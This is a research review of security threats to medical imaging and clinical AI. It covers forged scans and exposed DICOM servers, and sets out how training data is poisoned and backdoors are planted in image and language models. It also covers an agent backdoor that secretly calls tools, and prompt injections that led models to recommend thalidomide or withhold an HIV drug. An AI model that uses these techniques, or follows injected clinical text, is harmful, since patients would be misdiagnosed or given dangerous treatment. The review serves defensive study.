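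The researchers then revealed the attack and gave the radiologists the last 20 scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the injections and 87% of the removals. Three radiologists each read five scans of each kind, so these rates represent 9 and 13 out of 15 readings, and the improvement rests on very few cases. (The paper also gives rates of 70% and 90%, which match an average that includes the screening model.) The warning also led the radiologists to mistake some authentic scans for forgeries.

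One of the three radiologists noticed a pattern that revealed several of the injected tumours. Training might therefore help with injections, but a removed tumour leaves the reader nothing suspicious to examine. The same radiologist also read 20 scans in which half the nodules were real and half were simply pasted in. The radiologist caught all ten pasted nodules but called three real ones fake. The inpainting therefore seems to have made the other forgeries convincing.

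### Forgery with ordinary image editors

Forging a medical scan in 2019 required collecting scans and training a network, but a written request to a general image editor may now be enough. In *MedForge* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues used ten such editors, including Google's Nano-Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image, to make 60,000 forgeries of chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. Half added a disease to a healthy image, and half removed one.

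Mickael Tordjman's study tested whether 17 radiologists in six countries could recognise X-rays that AI had generated from scratch. The Radiological Society of North America reported the results in a press release, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The radiologists first rated the images' technical quality, and when then asked if anything seemed unusual, only 41% spontaneously identified the AI-generated ones. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%, and years of experience made no difference.

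Four AI models detected the ChatGPT images with 57% to 85% accuracy. GPT-4o, which had made the images, did best but still missed some. The urgent-care publication JUCM reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, so the fakes showed the intended findings clearly.

Forged X-rays are harder to detect when they are made from a real one. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged 320 real X-rays of diseased patients and 1,280 synthetic ones. They caught 56% of the fakes that a model had made from text alone, but only 34% of those it had made by editing a normal X-ray from a patient of the same sex and similar age.

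The researchers then showed each radiologist the edited fakes he or she had missed, next to a real X-ray with the same disease. This time the radiologists identified 79% of the fakes made by one model and 84% of those made by the other. Clinics rarely have such a comparison, and the study did not test whether a patient's earlier X-rays would work as well.

The radiologists also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. If 100 of the 100,000 X-rays in an archive were edited forgeries, readers with the same error rates would catch 34 of them and wrongly flag about 7,600 real ones. In practice they would probably raise fewer false alarms, because four out of five images in the experiment were fake, which may have made the radiologists suspicious. But less suspicious readers might also catch fewer forgeries.

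CT and MRI may be harder to judge. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a test in which 182 radiologists correctly recognised 91% of X-rays and 70% of CT images. However, the test used only 30 images, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why a forger can reach the scans

The DICOM standard dates from 1993, and as Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) explains, its designers assumed that the surrounding network would keep strangers out. A computer that contacts a DICOM server identifies itself by a name, called an application entity title. The server can check the name against a list, but the computer sends it in readable form, and anyone can copy it. The computer can also send a password or other credentials, but the standard allows servers to ignore them. After this exchange, most servers will carry out any command, including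 one to store a new image.

Mirsky and colleagues tested a hospital's network with its permission. They hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the network, then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images twice, once unencrypted and once over a connection that should have encrypted them but left the data readable. The imaging software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some hospital equipment is too old to support encryption.

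Newer products are not much safer by default. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues installed four PACS servers and two image viewers from five vendors. In their default configurations, none of the six required a login for DICOM connections or encrypted the images.

These weaknesses matter more when a server is open to the internet. Rapid7 found more than 30 such systems in British health care and blames unchanged default settings, long-lived equipment, and the lack of an up-to-date list of what outsiders can reach. Hospitals have also moved archives to the cloud, and *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (Yazdanmehr, 2023) reports that a configuration mistake or lack of knowledge often leaves these archives public.

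### How many servers are exposed

In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, written for the security vendor TrendAI, Huq and Alves counted 3,627 exposed DICOM servers. They used November and December 2025 data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and did not contact the servers. Only five servers used the port that DICOM reserves for encrypted connections, though others may have encrypted traffic on a different port.

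Any such count can include honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to look like vulnerable servers and record what attackers do. Huq and Alves tried to exclude them by using Shodan's honeypot score and discarding odd responses. Yaben and colleagues scanned the internet themselves in January 2026 and published the rules they used. They tried five common DICOM ports at each address, and 6,646 addresses answered.

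The team removed 1,419 addresses, the most under any rule, because they offered DICOM on more than three ports. Real installations rarely do this, and a separate scanning service showed that these addresses also offered an implausible number of unrelated services. The team removed another 1,194 because they did not send a software identifier that the DICOM standard requires. Dicompot, the most common DICOM decoy, omits this identifier, while every real viewer the team tested sends it. The other rules caught a few dozen addresses that repeated the scanner's own details back to it, sent the wrong type of message, or used an identifier from an old version of Dicompot.

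Together the rules removed 2,625 addresses, or 39%. Of the 4,021 that remained, 42 refused the connection. The other 3,979 accepted it without a login, and none of them used encryption.

This total is close to the vendor's 3,627, but the two lists probably differ a lot. Huq and Alves could not identify the software on 1,175 of the servers on their list because these sent no identifier. Yaben and colleagues treat a missing identifier as a sign of a decoy. If all 1,175 were decoys, the vendor's count would fall to 2,452. Another 526 appeared to run OsiriX, an image viewer, and Yaben and colleagues learned of 147 decoys that imitate it.

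The later count may be too low. The researchers acknowledge that the missing identifier may not be unique to decoys, so they may have discarded some real servers. They also scanned only five ports, so the count leaves out servers on other ports.

The team could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, so 3,979 should not be read as a number of hospitals. About half of the services had become unreachable by April. For ethical reasons, the team sent only a greeting and a test message, so it did not learn what the servers held. However, it cites an earlier scan by Yazdanmehr that found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 servers.

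The team also ran two Dicompot decoy servers for 324 days to see what attackers would do. Dicompot logged 23,405 sessions, but most were ordinary network noise, a fault that *DICOMHawk* (2026) also describes. The remaining 4,998 included 15 attempts to list every patient record, 12 of them from an academic institution that describes its network scans as harmless. The paper reports no downloads of images and mentions no attempt to plant one. Some attackers may have recognised the decoys and left, but these results are weak evidence that anyone is forging medical scans through exposed servers.

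### Signing a scan when the scanner makes it

Encryption protects a scan while it travels, but an intruder in the archive can still alter the stored copy. A digital signature stays with the file and would expose the change. It works as follows:

1. The hospital or manufacturer gives each scanner two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the scanner and a public key that anyone may have. A certificate from an authority that the hospital trusts records which scanner the public key belongs to.
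2. When the scanner finishes a scan, it computes a hash, H(m). Here m is the picture together with details such as the patient's identity and the time.
3. The scanner uses its private key to compute a signature, s = Sign(private key, H(m)), and stores s in the file with the certificate.
4. Before a viewer or diagnostic model uses the file, it computes the hash of the data it received, H(m′), and uses the public key to check whether s is a valid signature for that hash.

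If someone has changed even one pixel, H(m′) will differ from H(m) and the check will fail. An intruder who controls the archive could replace an unsigned hash with the hash of an altered scan, but can't sign the new hash without the private key. Mirsky and colleagues call signing at the scanner the best way to detect their attack, and the DICOM file format already has a place for signatures.

A valid signature proves only that the signed data have not changed since the scanner signed them, not that the right patient was in the scanner. Malicious software on the scanner's computer could alter the image before the scanner signs it, and Mirsky and colleagues list several known vulnerabilities in such computers. If the signature covers the image but not the patient's name, a forger can attach a genuine scan to the wrong person.

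A forger can also delete the signature. That will work as long as viewers accept unsigned scans, which they must do if the hospital has scanners that can't sign or receives images from clinics that don't.

Legitimate changes to a file can also invalidate its signature. In LungIMPACT, the hospitals replaced each patient's name with a code before the X-ray went to the cloud. If a signature had covered the name, every file would have failed the check when it arrived. The software that replaces the name could check the scanner's signature first and then add its own, but the model's operator would have to trust that software as well as the scanner.

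In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues knew of vendors that offered signatures but had never seen a hospital use them. Newer evidence is scarce, but the vendor RT Medical, in a blog post about Tordjman's study, calls signatures "still sparsely adopted". The reasons are probably much the same as for encryption. Scanners, archives and viewers all have to support signatures, and somebody has to issue and renew certificates for machines that stay in service for many years. A hospital that signs only some of its scans gets little protection, because a forger can pass off an altered scan as one of the unsigned ones.

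An alternative is to hide a watermark in the image itself, where tampering will damage it. The damage can show roughly which part of the scan has changed, but the watermark adds noise that might interfere with the diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used one.

### Looking for traces of forgery

A forgery detector needs only the finished image, which it checks for traces left by a generator. In *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, Solaiyappan and Wen (2021) reported almost perfect accuracy on scans from CT-GAN, but they had only 106 tampered images, all from that one generator. On whole images, their neural networks did little better than guessing. They got their best results after cropping each image around the known site of the nodule and adding many rotated and shifted copies, but a hospital would not know where to crop if a tumour had been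 removed.

Detectors designed for photographs don't transfer well to medicine. Some look for breaks in a camera's noise pattern, but a CT scanner calculates its image from many X-ray measurements, which changes the noise. When Mirsky and colleagues tried one such detector on their forgeries, it didn't work without modification. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about tools for photographs and faces, and uses fakes from 12 medical image generators to train a better detector. *CTForensics* (2026) provides a set of 75,990 CT images for the same purpose, covering ten generators.

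The main difficulty is detecting forgeries from a generator that was not represented in the detector's training data. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on forgeries from one generator and tested on forgeries from others. It beat earlier detectors by 9.1 points of AUC and also marks the part of the scan that looks forged. According to the paper, an earlier anomaly-detection method works well on added tumours but poorly on removed ones, because the filled-in region closely resembles healthy tissue. A forger can also run a public detector on each forgery and use only those it doesn't flag.

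Signs of forgery based on medical knowledge may stay useful longer than the traces left by a particular image generator. The doctors who advised Chen and colleagues looked for uneven noise and blurred edges, but also for disease that makes no medical sense, such as a brain tumour with no swelling around it and no pressure on nearby tissue.

A signature check works equally well against every image generator, including future ones, and should almost never flag an unaltered file. But it can't check unsigned images, whether they are already in an archive or submitted with an insurance claim. A detector can examine these, but it gives only a probability, and someone then has to decide what to do about each suspicious scan. An insurer could reasonably require signed images for new claims and use a detector on older ones, but it shouldn't reject a claim on the detector's score alone.

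## Corrupted training data and tampered models

Data poisoning is an attack on a model's training examples, and it may happen months before a patient arrives. Someone who can edit the finished weights, or who supplies the model, can get the same result without altering a hospital's data.

### How wrong labels change what a model learns

Suppose a training set contains 900 X-rays with a certain kind of nodule, all correctly labelled, and an attacker adds 100 similar X-rays labelled "no nodule". The model can't tell the two groups apart, so no set of weights will fit both. With the usual loss function, the loss is lowest when the model's score for such an image equals the share of them labelled "nodule":

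900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9

At a threshold of 0.5, the model still reports these nodules. The attacker would need more than 900 mislabelled images to hide them, and that number rises with every correct example the hospital collects.

Wrong labels also tend to be noticeable in testing. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which flipped labels visibly lowered the ordinary test scores of simple classifiers on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

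### Why a backdoor passes ordinary tests

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To make one, the attacker might take X-rays that show nodules, add a small white square to the corner of each, and label them "no nodule". The training program then minimises

Σ loss( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ ) + Σ loss( f(B(xⱼ); w), t )

The left sum covers the clean examples and the right sum covers the poisoned ones. B(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants. A large network can usually make both sums small by classifying ordinary images correctly and outputting t whenever an image contains the square.

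If the attacker has poisoned 100 images, all 100 training images with both a nodule and a square have the wrong label, so the best score for them is 0 / (0 + 100) = 0. Adding 10,000 clean X-rays would not change this, because none of them has a square. The attacker only needs enough poisoned images for the network to learn that the square matters, and researchers try to measure that number in experiments.

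Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested a backdoor attack on a public set of 4,708 chest X-rays, each shrunk to 28 pixels square. Tamang added a white square three pixels wide to about 47 of them (1%) and changed their labels. The resulting models gave the attacker's chosen answer on 98.9% of test images with the square. On ordinary test images, their accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data, so a hospital that tested only on ordinary images would have had no reason to suspect tampering. When Tamang poisoned 10% of the images, average accuracy on ordinary ones fell to 75.6%, so an attacker who poisons too many may be noticed.

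The attacker also has to get the trigger into an image later. That is easy for a dermatologist who photographs moles and sends the pictures to an insurer, but harder for an outsider who wants to harm one hospital patient. The trigger could instead be a feature some patients already have, such as one linked to age or ethnicity. Nobody would then have to alter their scans, but correct training examples from similar patients could weaken the effect of the poisoned ones.

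### Medical misinformation in training text

Developers train language models on text collected from the public web, so an attacker may be able to poison one without access to the developer or the hospital. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a test of this in *Nature Medicine*. According to their hospital, NYU Langone, an attacker could publish false articles just before a scheduled collection of web pages and hide the text from human visitors with invisible HTML. One of the articles the researchers invented was a study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

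The researchers used the Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with it. Models trained on the altered text produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

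The researchers next looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that would have an effect. For their main result, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

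TechSpot also reports that, at this level, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, but that figure includes mistakes an uncorrupted model would also make. The attack made the model somewhat more likely to give harmful answers, but it did not let the attacker choose the answer to a particular question, as a backdoor would.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and few of those questions are likely to cover what an attacker has planted. A hospital that compared models by their scores could therefore choose a poisoned one. TechSpot reports that neither more careful prompts nor further training on instructions removed the effect of the poisoning.

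The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter model LLaMA 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They multiplied the smaller attack by 20 because LLaMA 2 had 20 times as much training text, which assumes that an attacker needs to corrupt a fixed share of the data. The assumption is reasonable because many accurate claims about vaccines dilute the false ones, much as correctly labelled X-rays diluted the mislabelled ones.

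As a defence, Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the known relationships between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The filter picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph supports the statements about them. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

This filter doesn't need access to the training data and runs on ordinary computers. But it can only check claims that the graph covers, and it depends on the graph being right. Developers often build such graphs from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigates whether an attacker could corrupt the graphs with fake papers. A hospital would want a graph that experts had checked.

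### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents to poison a model. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

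Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text. They then measured the perplexity of what each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

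The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

The difference between a count and a share is easiest to see with round numbers:

250 / 1,000,000 = 0.025%

250 / 10,000,000 = 0.0025%

If an attack needed 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have to plant 1,000 items in a collection of one million and 10,000 in a collection of ten million. If it needs 250 items regardless of the collection's size, the larger collection is no harder to poison, and may be easier, because it probably draws on more sources that an attacker can reach.

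This backdoor made the models produce gibberish rather than wrong diagnoses, and a clinician would notice gibberish at once. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

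Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern in two other kinds of attack. One made a model switch from English to German. The other used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on new examples, to make the assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

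An attacker may need more than 250 poisoned examples, though. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use one of its software tools. This is closer to what could hurt a patient, since some medical agents can order drugs. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those were almost half the data. It became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

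### How far the result extends to hospitals

Abtahi and colleagues applied these findings to health care. They reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, whatever the size of its training set. They also wrote eight scenarios to show how this might happen.

In one scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to a hospital archive of a million, and a pneumonia model retrained on that archive starts to miss the disease in certain groups of patients. In another, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI note-taking software records the visits faithfully, and the hospital later trains its diagnostic models on the records. At $100 to $400 a person, this would cost $20,000 to $200,000. The visits would be real and the billing accurate, so ordinary fraud checks might find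 nothing wrong.

All eight scenarios are hypothetical. The researchers rated their confidence as medium in five and low in three. None received a high rating, which required direct support from experiments relevant to health care. The researchers also estimated how long a hospital would take to discover each attack, from 3-6 months for a poisoned scheduling system to 3-5 years for a poisoned system that allocates organs. These estimates are expert judgements, because nobody has measured how long it takes to discover a real case.

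Souly and colleagues studied only text, so extending their finding to images needs particular care. Abtahi and colleagues write that it takes roughly 200 to 400 poisoned samples to compromise an image model, whether its training set has 10,000 images or a million. They cite BadNets, an early paper on backdoors, and according to their table, the experiments mostly used standard collections of everyday pictures.

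Carlini and Terzis provide better evidence in an older paper, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). They poisoned models that learn from images paired with text, as many medical foundation models do. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked equally well on training sets of 50,000 and 3 million images, but with 75 it weakened once the training set reached about a million. A fixed number of poisoned examples can therefore be enough for images too, but the size of the dataset matters when that number is close to the minimum needed.

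*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports a less favourable result for the attacker. The researchers kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 while increasing the size of the dataset and the number of categories. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% with 2,000 categories to 91.8% with 4,000 and 47.3% with 6,000. The success rate of an older kind of attack fell from almost 100% to almost zero. But the paper's backdoor was meant to reach every category, and the attacker had only six poisoned images per category with 2,000 categories and two with 6,000. A diagnostic model usually has far fewer categories, so the result doesn't show that a large medical dataset is safe.

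In the pneumonia scenario, correctly labelled images could also outweigh the mislabelled ones. Suppose the targeted group accounts for 100,000 of the million images, and 5,000 of those show pneumonia and are correctly labelled. If the attacker adds 250 more pneumonia images from the same group, labelled as healthy, the model's best score for such a patient falls only to 5,000 / 5,250, or about 0.95, so it would still report pneumonia. To succeed, the attack would need a trigger that is rare in the clean images, or samples designed to do more than carry a wrong label. Either may be possible, but the 250-document result does not establish it.

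A small, distinctive mark is a much more credible threat. Tamang needed only about 47 images, though the images were tiny and the dataset was small. Nobody has shown that a few hundred images could make a large, modern diagnostic model overlook one disease in one group of people.

### One dishonest hospital in a federated network

In federated learning, a central server averages the hospitals' updates and applies the result:

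w_new = w + (1/K) · Σ Δₖ

K is the number of hospitals and Δₖ is the update from hospital k. Suppose nine honest hospitals each send an update of +0.1 for a certain weight, and a tenth sends −4.9. The average is (0.9 − 4.9) / 10 = −0.4, so the tenth hospital alone has made the weight fall instead of rise.

Robust averaging limits this kind of influence. The server might take the median of the updates for each weight, or discard the highest and lowest before averaging. In the example, the median is still 0.1 despite the extreme value.

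A careful attacker sends values within the range of honest updates, which vary because hospitals have different patients. Suppose the nine honest values are evenly spread from −0.10 to 0.30, with a median of 0.10. If the tenth hospital sends −0.10, the median falls to 0.075. The change is small, but the attacker can push in the same direction on many weights in every round of training. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past robust averaging by keeping their updates within the normal range. The honest hospitals may do little to undo a backdoor, because none of their images contain the trigger.

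Robust averaging can also harm honest participants. A children's hospital or a centre for rare cancers may send unusual updates because its patients are unusual, and a server that discards outliers would not learn from them. Some privacy methods also hide individual updates from the server, so it can't compare them.

The weakness in the averaging is well understood, but there is little direct evidence about how well such an attack would work against a real network of hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues report a success rate of at least 60% when one participant in a simulated network has 250 poisoned samples, but the main paper they cite for this figure is about fine-tuning a language model, not federated learning.

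### Models from outside suppliers

Hospitals rarely train a model from scratch. They buy a product or adapt a foundation model that someone else has trained, and either may contain a backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious supplier does not need to hide a few bad examples among many good ones. The supplier controls the training and can poison as much of the data as it likes, so a defence that works against small amounts of poisoned data may fail.

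Someone who gets hold of the finished weights can also edit them directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a method that inserts a false medical fact by changing 1.1% of a language model's weights. The researchers tested it on 1,025 false facts, and the model's performance on other medical tasks stayed about the same. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* reports a similar result for breast cancer. The researchers poisoned and edited a public clinical model and found its answers extremely hard to distinguish from the clean version's by standard measures.

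A hospital can detect changes made to a model after its release by comparing the model file's hash with one the supplier has signed, as with a signed scan. This check is easy and worth doing, but it cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed the hash.

The compromised part of a system can be much smaller than the model. Some medical foundation models classify an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each diagnosis and choosing the closest match. A developer can adapt such a model without changing its weights by training only a prompt, a short list of numbers placed in front of each diagnosis. Hospitals with few labelled images may find this attractive, and people share these prompts online.

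*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that hides a backdoor in the prompt. The attacker trains the prompt together with a faint noise pattern, so that the model gives correct answers on clean images and the answer the attacker chose when the noise is present. Earlier work had achieved success rates above 90% this way. Khan and colleagues moved infected prompts between four medical models and found that the backdoor sometimes transferred, depending on the pair of models and the dataset.

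The researchers also tried to repair infected prompts by training a new prompt on a small set of clean images and pushing it away from the infected one. This removed the backdoor more consistently than blurring or compressing the images did. A hospital with trustworthy labelled images could also train its own prompt instead of downloading one.

Building a model in-house does not avoid the problem either. Abtahi and colleagues note that hospital staff can poison an internal model just as easily as a commercial one, and that in-house teams usually start from someone else's foundation model. They imagine an attacker who affects 50 to 200 institutions by planting 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples at one supplier. The attack depends on the backdoor surviving each hospital's fine-tuning. Researchers have designed some backdoors to survive fine-tuning, but results for ordinary ones are mixed.

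### Provenance, filtering and retraining

A provenance record states where each training example came from, who added or changed it, and when. It makes searching for poisoned examples much more practical, although it does not identify them by itself. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 images, one of which adds 250 poisoned images. A random check of 1,000 images from the whole collection has only about a 22% chance of including any of them. If auditors instead check 1,000 images from each hospital, they can expect about 12 poisoned images in the dishonest hospital's sample. They still have to recognise the poisoned images, and checking all 50 hospitals takes 50 times as much work as checking a single sample of 1,000.

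Provenance records also help after an attack. If investigators learn that one technician's account added false images, they can remove everything from that account and retrain the model. Without such records, they may have to discard the whole dataset. But the paid patients in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario would have provenance records that look legitimate, because their visits really took place.

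Data filters look for poisoned examples directly. One common method, activation clustering, compares the features a trained network computes for images with the same label. The network gives a poisoned image its label because of the trigger, so that image's features differ from the others'. The method divides the images with each label into two groups and flags the smaller one if it is suspiciously small. On the chest X-rays, this caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every level of poisoning Tamang tried.

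On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method worked well until Tamang poisoned 10% of the images. It then caught none of the poisoned images, and the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The method probably failed because the program was set to flag a group only if it made up 35% or less of the images with that label. Each of the ten categories had about 5,000 images, and the attack added another 5,000 to one of them, so both the clean and the poisoned group were well above that limit. A second detector, which looks for unusual directions of variation in the features, did little better than guessing. This kind of failure is especially relevant to models from a malicious supplier, who can use as much poisoned data as necessary.

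Filters can also look for examples with a very low loss, which poisoned examples often have because networks usually learn a backdoor more easily than a real task. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) explains that some clean examples have an equally low loss, and no fixed cut-off separates them from poisoned ones. Its proposed method repeatedly selects the examples with the lowest loss and trains on them, producing a model that has learned the backdoor especially well and can help find the remaining poisoned examples. In medicine, any filter that removes unusual examples might also remove cases of rare diseases, so someone with clinical knowledge should review what it rejects.

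A hospital that can't see the training data can still fine-tune the model on its own clean data. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that this greatly weakened backdoors in a range of image models, even when the defender didn't know how the attack worked. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned language model on clean text, its backdoor weakened more slowly. The hospital usually can't confirm that the backdoor is gone, because it doesn't know the trigger.

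Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This is true for a developer, but a hospital that buys a finished product often has neither the data nor the weights, so it depends on the supplier to do the inspection. Poisoning may not be the hospital's most urgent problem, either. For tools that look up documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes hostile instructions in those documents as often more pressing than corrupted training data.

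### Comparing one model with another

An attacker who has poisoned one model will usually not have poisoned another that learned from different data, so the two should disagree when the trigger appears. Abtahi and colleagues base their main defence, MEDLEY, on this idea. It runs several models from different suppliers, along with older versions of the same model, and records how often they normally disagree. Staff investigate if disagreement suddenly rises, especially if it is concentrated in one group of patients.

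MEDLEY is a proposal that nobody has validated in a clinic. Abtahi and colleagues say they do not know how many alerts it would produce, how many would be false, or what it would cost to run several models on every patient. The number of alerts could be a serious problem, because in LungIMPACT the software and the radiology report disagreed on about 30% of X-rays without any known attack. If an attacker had used a trigger on 20 of the trial's roughly 93,000 X-rays, that rate would have risen by at most about 0.02 percentage points, which no one would notice in the totals.

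Comparing models' outputs is more useful for the individual patient. If one model reports a large tumour and another reports a normal lung, a radiologist can recheck the scan before anyone acts on it, whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. A hospital could limit the extra work by asking for a second look only when the disagreement would change treatment. Two products built on the same foundation model may share its backdoor and give the same wrong answer, so the hospital would also need to know which foundation model each product started from. An inventory of components could list this.

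## Instructions hidden in records, documents and images

Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in a language model's input. It works even if nobody has tampered with the model, because the attacker only has to get text into the material the model receives, such as a letter from another clinic, a scanned form or a message from a patient.

### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

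A language model receives a single sequence of tokens. For a hospital assistant, the sequence might consist of the developer's instructions, s, the clinician's question, q, and the patient's record, r. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | s, q, r)

The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The formula doesn't distinguish s as a command from r as information. Developers put special markers between the parts and train the model to give s priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples, which no separate program enforces.

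Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. Standard language models have no separate channel for data. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of security measures for health-care agents, notes that because prompts contain both data and instructions, ordinary data tampering can become an injection.

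Separating instructions from data is even harder in medicine, because many sentences in a record are supposed to influence the answer. A cardiologist's letter may advise stopping a drug, and an assistant that ignored this advice would be dangerous. An attacker can therefore write a false recommendation in the style of a doctor's note instead of a command.

In a direct injection, the hostile text arrives in the user's message, written either by the user or by someone who altered the message on its way to the model. In an indirect injection, the text is in material the system retrieves, such as a web page, an email or a database record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an indirect attacker needs no access to the conversation, only the ability to place content where the system will find it.

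### How one note changed a newborn's treatment

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) gives an example adapted from a medical exam question. A woman with HIV has given birth, and her detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk of infection. The researchers gave the case to MDAgents, a research system that can have several copies of a language model discuss a patient as a team of specialists. MDAgents recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection.

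The researchers then added one note to the record. The note described reassurance as the expert consensus but gave the system no orders. Every member of the team received the record with this note, and the system now recommended reassurance and follow-up. The baby's history and test results had not changed, but a clinician who followed the new advice would have withheld the preventive drug.

Such a note could enter a real record when doctors copy text into progress notes from earlier notes and other systems, as they often do. An assistant may also retrieve documents from outside the record. The experiment began with the note already in place, so it didn't measure how hard it would be to put one there.

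Sakib and colleagues tested 591 exam questions with eight kinds of injected passage, of which two were commands and six were persuasive text. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to the wrong one they had chosen at random. With Qwen3.8-27B, 28.7% of attacks succeeded against a single model and 26.8% against the MDAgents team. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded more often against the team (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

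Majority voting can correct one team member's mistake, but not if most members make the same one. In the Llama teams, most members agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of the records without an attack and almost two-thirds with one.

### Unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a language model, 108 with an injection and 108 without. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per condition on each of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

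In each attacked conversation, a program added text to the patient's second message, which asked for treatment. Some of the added text used details of the patient's case to promote red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. For most of the more dangerous recommendations, the researchers invented study findings or guidelines. One scenario promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea.

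The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in four of the 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each gave it in all 36 of their attacked conversations. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. When the patient then asked about safety, the next answer still contained the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 conversations.

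The paper also reports success rates by level of harm, but these don't match its list of scenarios. The list has five scenarios with extremely high harm, which would make 45 attacked conversations, but the results give 36. The overall and per-model figures don't depend on harm level.

In October 2025, the researchers tried a refined attack on three leading models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario. Code in the patient's browser added hidden text to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of the three recommended it without the attack. Because the researchers tested only one scenario, these results can't show how often other attacks would work.

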